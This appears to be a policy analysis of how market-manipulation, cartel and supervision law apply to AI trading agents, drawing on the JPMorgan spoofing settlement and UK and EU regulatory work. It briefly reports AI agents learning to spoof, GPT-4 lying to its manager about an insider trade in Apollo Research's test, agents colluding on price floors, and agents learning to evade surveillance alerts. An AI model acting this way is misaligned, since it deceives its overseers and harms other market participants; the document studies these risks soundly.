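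A halt could also hinder a central bank's emergency bond purchases. The Bank of England relied on market prices as a reference when it bought gilts in 2022, and a market-wide halt would remove those prices for every gilt it covered.

There is no public sign that the idea had become a formal proposal by early December 2026. Project Logos, the simulation Breeden had in mind, has not yet published results. To test a market-wide stop, its researchers would need agents that act as dealers as well as portfolio managers, so they could see whether anyone was still willing to buy after the stop began.

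## Market manipulation law and the supervision of AI traders

Market manipulation law often depends on a trader's motive, unlike order limits and trading halts, which work regardless of it. Authorities usually prove motive with messages that traders sent one another. In September 2020 the American bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million, the largest sum the CFTC had ever obtained, over spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled) in precious metals and US Treasuries. Its traders had described what they were doing in online chats. If a trading program learned to spoof by itself, authorities would have no such chats to use as evidence.

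### Eight years of spoofing at JPMorgan

The bank admitted in a settlement with the Department of Justice (2020) that traders on its Treasuries desk had spoofed thousands of times between 2008 and early 2016. They often hid part of the small order they wanted to fill and fully displayed the large order they meant to cancel.

On 9 December 2009, for example, a trader bid for 25 Treasury bond futures, each covering $100,000 of bonds. Ten seconds later he offered to sell 5,000 of them one price step higher. To other traders, it looked as if someone was selling $500 million of bonds, and within 114 milliseconds they had sold him his 25 contracts. He cancelled the large order about half a second later. The trick saved him $31.25 per contract compared with paying the higher price, or roughly $780 in total.

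JPMorgan's small savings from spoofing Treasuries added up to $51.7 million, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2020), and other traders lost at least $105.7 million. About two-thirds of their losses were in the bonds themselves and the rest in futures.

Many of the traders deceived were computer programs. In 2010 the head of the Treasuries desk explained to a colleague how large visible orders on one bond platform, eSpeed, made other firms' computers change their prices on another, BrokerTec, where he had partly hidden orders waiting. Two years later he called a similar trade "a little razzle dazzle to juke the algos". Another trader wrote "i spoof brokertec 2's", where "2's" are two-year notes.

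The metals desk also moved prices to protect other positions. In November 2008 the bank stood to pay $5 million on an option unless the gold price exceeded $760 an ounce at the next London fixing. Before the fixing, a trader placed buy orders, some of them fake, to push the price over that level, and gold fixed at $762. This resembles the hypothetical agent that takes a derivative position and then moves the bond market. But that agent needed forced sellers to make a profit, whereas the bank could save $5 million with a small price move because the option's payoff jumped at a single price.

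The CFTC (2020) divided the $920.2 million into a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million for traders who had lost money, and $172.0 million that the bank had gained. Prosecutors charged the bank with wire fraud but agreed to drop the case if it met the terms of an agreement for three years, and a court dismissed the charges in March 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Deferred Prosecution Agreement* page. The $920.2 million was 5.3 times the bank's gain. A bank that cared only about average profit would still have expected to make money if it had put the chance of getting caught below 19%.

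### The same orders without the chats

A program could learn spoofing by trial and error far more easily than a trade like Citigroup's in 2004, because the reward arrives within a second, each attempt risks little, and the program can try again minutes later. Byrd's simulated trader, which was rewarded only for profit, learned to spoof on its own.

If such a program had placed JPMorgan's orders, investigators would still have had the order records, which can be revealing. For example, the Department of Justice counted a metals trader's futures orders over 50 minutes on 18 January 2012, when he was selling gold for a hedge fund.

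| | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 246 | 71 |
| Contracts ordered | 2,661 | 6,586 |
| Share of orders that hid part of their size | 3% | 94% |
| Contracts traded | 74 | 1,028 |

The trader was trying to sell, yet he entered more than three times as many buy orders as sell orders. He displayed the full size of nearly all the buy orders, and traded less than 3% of the contracts in them. An honest market maker also cancels most orders, but has no obvious reason to hide the size of orders on only one side of the market.

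If the firm had kept the exact version of the program and its data, investigators could rerun it thousands of times to see whether it ever left the large order in place after the small one had traded. They could not test a person this way. But even if the program reliably cancelled the large order, that would not establish that anybody at the firm intended it to. In the first criminal trial under the American spoofing ban, Michael Coscia had hired a programmer to build software that placed and cancelled large orders, and the programmer testified against him. If a developer had asked a program only to make a profit, there would be no instruction to cancel orders that could serve as evidence of intent.

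American lawyers see this as a serious problem. Joe Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, argues in an article presented in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead. Lawyers at another firm raise the same difficulty for the main securities fraud provision and the wire fraud statute, according to Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026).

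The problem is smaller once someone has warned the firm. JPMorgan received internal alerts, questions from the exchange and the CFTC, and an allegation from one of its own traders. A firm that kept a spoofing program running after such warnings could hardly claim ignorance. The problem is greatest before the first warning, so firms have a reason not to look too closely.

A language-model agent may write down its reasoning, and those notes could serve as evidence, as the chats did, though they would be incomplete. In Apollo Research's test, GPT-4 usually gave its manager a false reason for trading on the inside tip. Notes that did mention misleading other traders would show what the agent was doing, but a court would still have to decide whether to attribute that purpose to the firm.

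### What each law requires

| Rule | What the authority must show | Spoofing that a program learned by itself |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel before the order trades | Hard to prove |
| US ban on manipulative devices | Intent or recklessness | Easier once the firm has had a warning |
| US securities fraud rule, section 17(a)(3) | Negligence, in a civil case | Possible if the firm tested or watched the program carelessly |
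| EU and UK market abuse rules | A false signal or artificial price, or the likelihood of one | Covered |
| Criminal manipulation in the EU and UK | Generally intent | Hard to prove |
| CFTC duty to supervise | Inadequate supervision | Covered, even if no other breach occurred |

The ban on spoofing covers trading on futures exchanges but not trading in the bonds themselves. For bond trading, the SEC can use section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which forbids business practices that operate as a fraud on buyers.

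Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, and the version Britain kept after Brexit, define manipulation mainly by its effects. An order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to secure an abnormal price. This applies whether a person or a program chose the order. German prosecutors cleared Citigroup's traders because the older law required an intent to deceive, which a regulator bringing a civil case under the current rules does not have to prove.

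Under Article 12, a trader can defend such an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and conformed with accepted market practice. Because the firm has to supply the reason, it is at a disadvantage when nobody can explain its model's decision. In an American spoofing case, the lack of an explanation helps the defendant, because the authority has to prove intent.

Some lawyers want to extend the emphasis on effects to criminal law. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime*, a conference paper, proposes defining manipulation by market harm instead of the trader's state of mind. This would close the legal gap for programs that learn to spoof, but harm is not a reliable sign of guilt. Pension funds did great harm by selling gilts in September 2022, when they were only trying to pay their lenders. The definition would need an exception for honest trades, and courts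 would soon have to ask again why someone had traded.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns that someone could manipulate a market without placing a misleading order, by corrupting the data that trading models read. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers "any other behaviour" that gives false signals, and the AFM suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret those words to include corrupted data.

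### Collusion without an agreement

Cartel law fits learning programs worst of all. A breach of Section 1 of America's Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The EU and Britain also forbid "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but still require some contact between the firms. Rivals may lawfully watch and respond to each other's prices, even if everyone charges more as a result.

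Authorities have caught bond dealers because the dealers talked to each other. In February 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined four banks a total of more than £100 million because their traders shared sensitive information about gilts in private chatrooms between 2009 and 2013. A fifth bank, Deutsche Bank, was not fined because it had reported the conduct.

The speculators in the Wharton simulations never exchanged a message, so the same authority would have had no communications to use as evidence. Language-model agents that propose a price floor by e-mail, as several did in the vending-machine games, would be much easier to pursue.

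A middle case would arise if dealers all bought a pricing program from one supplier, knowing that it used their rivals' confidential data. An authority could then argue that each dealer had joined an arrangement through the supplier. The American government made a similar argument in 2024 against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. An authority would find it much harder to accuse dealers that separately used the same general-purpose language model without sharing data through it.

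The regulator could also use market abuse rules, which can apply to an artificial price even if no one agreed to set it. But it would have to show what the competitive price would have been. In a thinly traded gilt, half a penny of extra spread could come from collusion or from a dealer's worry about the next budget.

### Who answers for an agent's trades

American futures law treats what an employee or agent does for a company as the company's own act, even if the company was not at fault. Congress wrote the rule with people in mind, and it is unclear whether software counts as an agent, but a firm would struggle to deny responsibility for orders sent in its name. Firms registered with the CFTC also have a separate duty to supervise, which is simpler to apply because the CFTC can enforce it without proving manipulation.

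In Britain, banks and most other financial firms must also make named senior managers responsible for their main activities, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his or her area. For a trading agent, those steps would probably include testing it, limiting its permissions and acting on alerts. The rule gives at least one person at the firm a career reason to care about a penalty, even though it might come years after the profit.

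A broker has to check orders before they reach the market, and in the EU and Britain it must report suspicious ones. It is not usually responsible for a customer's strategy. Retail customers are responsible for their own accounts, but someone who told an agent to make money and left it to trade will seldom have intended any particular order. A regulator may see little point in pursuing thousands of such people over small sums.

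The developer of the model is usually the party least likely to be liable, because it doesn't place the orders and may not know that a customer is using its model to trade. A firm that lost money could sue the developer under their contract, but the contract may well exclude such losses. The party best able to change the model's general behaviour therefore has the weakest legal reason to do so, although its reputation would suffer if the model caused harm.

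Agents that create other agents could make the chain harder to follow. The AFM proposes that every agent able to send, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it, and that any agent created by another should inherit its creator's regulatory status. This modest and useful proposal would work through brokers and exchanges, which already control access, but not on unauthorised platforms where agents might trade directly with each other. The AFM adds that such a platform might itself need a licence under EU law.

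The EU's AI Act adds little to securities law, which still provides the detailed rules for trading agents in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading securities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, a duty that might indirectly cover a model that many traders use.

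### What supervisors can see

Transaction reports in the EU and Britain identify the person or algorithm inside an investment firm that made each trading decision. With these reports and exchanges' order records, a supervisor can connect thousands of trades to one program. The supervisor cannot tell from the identifier which language model the program used, what its instructions were, or whether its developers had recently retrained it.

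The AFM wants firms to keep that history, including model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and every human intervention. It also wants evidence that safeguards still work after retraining, which can weaken them. Without such records, nobody can rerun a program to test how it treats its large orders. The AFM also warns against relying on a language model's own account of past trades, because the model may invent plausible details to fill gaps in the data.

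Surveillance is weaker across markets than within one. The head of JPMorgan's Treasuries desk placed his misleading orders on one platform and his real ones on another, so each platform had a record of only half the pattern. America's consolidated audit trail tracks orders for shares and options from start to finish, but it does not cover Treasuries. Brokers report their completed Treasury trades, but these reports leave out the orders that a spoofer cancels.

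An agent could also learn to avoid detection. The AFM's pessimistic scenario for ten years ahead includes systems that work out which behaviour triggers alerts and which trades are easiest to justify. The AFM treats this as an outer limit, not a forecast. But a firm could get a similar result today by penalising a program for every alert, just as a penalty in training can favour disguised spoofing.

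Some manipulation strategies can be found only by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) used simulated traders trained by reinforcement learning to study the manipulation of benchmarks, which are published reference prices like the London gold fixing. Researchers can inspect everything in a simulation, including the strategy behind each trade, which records of real trades do not show. Supervisors could use similar experiments to decide which patterns to look for.

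### Parliament's request for AI stress tests

The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. In her reply of 1 April 2026, Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable but did not promise the tests the committee wanted.

The Bank of England described three other exercises. One explores how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, so that the Bank's ordinary stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. Another adds AI to tests of cyber attacks and operational failures. The third simulates trading agents to see when they herd, and became Project Logos in June. None of them yet involves asking a bank or hedge fund to show what its own agents would do if gilt yields rose by 130 basis points in three days.

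Such a test would be difficult to design while so few firms let agents trade. The Bank could start by asking firms to run their agents through a replay of September 2022 and report the orders the agents would have sent. Accounts of the episode are probably in the agents' training text, so the Bank would have to change the dates and prices because the agents might recognise it. A replay of recorded prices can't show how far the orders would have moved the market, so the Bank would then have to add them up and estimate their effect.

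The committee also wanted the Treasury to bring the main AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime by the end of 2026. This regime lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury has designated them. By April, more than a year after the regime began, it had designated none. Insurance Journal reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was tackling the problem "to some extent" but that she was perplexed by the Treasury's inertia. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, expected the first decisions during 2026 and would not name the companies under consideration.

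Designation would help if a widely used model failed or an attacker altered it. It would help less if the model worked normally but led hundreds of agents to make the same trade, because the regime focuses on failures and disruptions in a supplier's service.

Since the letter, the Bank has published its survey of AI use, asked whether markets need a new way to stop faulty models, and warned in November that capable agents are hard to control. Most of this work has been fact-finding, and by early December there was no public sign of a new binding rule for trading agents.

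### Guidance from abroad

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out 12 practices for financial firms. The board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, published them for comment on 10 June. Four concern the organisation as a whole: oversight by directors, a framework for managing AI risks, clear responsibilities and continuous learning. Six cover individual uses of AI: risk assessment, model selection, data quality, explainability, testing and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers.

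A bank that followed the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for managing AI would know which agents it had, who was responsible for each, and how to replace a supplier that failed. The practices are optional, and the final version was due in October. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help. Their main limitation for bond markets is that they cover only how each firm manages its own AI, so even if every bank followed all 12, the banks' agents could still sell the same gilts on the same morning.

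Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 in an August letter that many jurisdictions lacked procedures for managing how advanced models are developed and deployed. In *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, Randall (2026) called this the letter's most urgent warning. Bailey also wrote that such models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

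The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, recommended in 2021 that firms make senior managers responsible for AI and test their algorithms before and during use. Its March 2025 consultation report surveyed newer uses and risks, including misuse and dependence on a few suppliers, but left any further recommendations for later.

American regulators have mostly relied on existing law. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their ordinary duties apply when they use AI. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on predictive software, but that rule concerned brokers' conflicts of interest with their customers and would not have stopped an agent from spoofing.

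### Are the existing rules enough?

The Bank of England calls its approach "technology-agnostic". A rule against misleading orders applies whether they are placed by telephone, by an algorithm or by a language model, so regulators don't have to rewrite it each time the technology changes. A special rule for AI would also need a definition of AI, and firms could redesign their systems to fall outside it. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to the safe adoption of AI. That is weak evidence that the rules are adequate, because firms have more reason to complain about rules that stop them from using AI than about rules that are too lax.

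The neutral approach works well against spoofing by regulated firms in the EU and Britain. In the United States, the duty to supervise covers much of the conduct that the intent requirement excludes. American regulators could strengthen that duty without a new theory of machine intent by stating that a firm which trains a program on profit alone and never checks it for spoofing has failed to supervise it. Prosecutors would still find criminal cases difficult, but firms would have a clear reason to check their programs for spoofing.

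The approach is much less convincing for agents outside regulated firms. A retail customer has no compliance department, and a hedge fund abroad may answer to a regulator that has never asked about its agents. In principle, market abuse rules apply to both, as they do to anyone who trades the instruments covered. To enforce them, however, an authority has to notice the pattern, identify the owner and obtain records that the owner may not have kept. A sponsor-of-record and a basic duty to keep logs would help more than another prohibition.

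Trading algorithms can harm other investors without breaking any rule. The AFM describes algorithms that detect a large investor's order from its traces in the market and buy first, so the investor pays more. They use no inside information, only public data and what they have learned from practice. Human traders have always tried to do this, but the AFM is concerned that learning programs could do it so consistently that pension funds stop trading in open markets. Hall's imagined system Flo sells because it predicts that a pension fund will have to sell, and its trades would often be legal because they too would rely on no inside information.

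The same is true of a thousand agents that read the same inflation figure and sell. None of them has misled anyone or made an agreement, and punishing them would mean forbidding investors to sell on bad news. The AFM asks whether authorities need further powers for cases in which the interaction of models disrupts a market, but does not say what those powers should be. Limits on leverage would probably be more suitable than conduct rules, because they reduce the damage when many agents sell at once, whatever their reasons, and don't require a supervisor to find anyone at fault.
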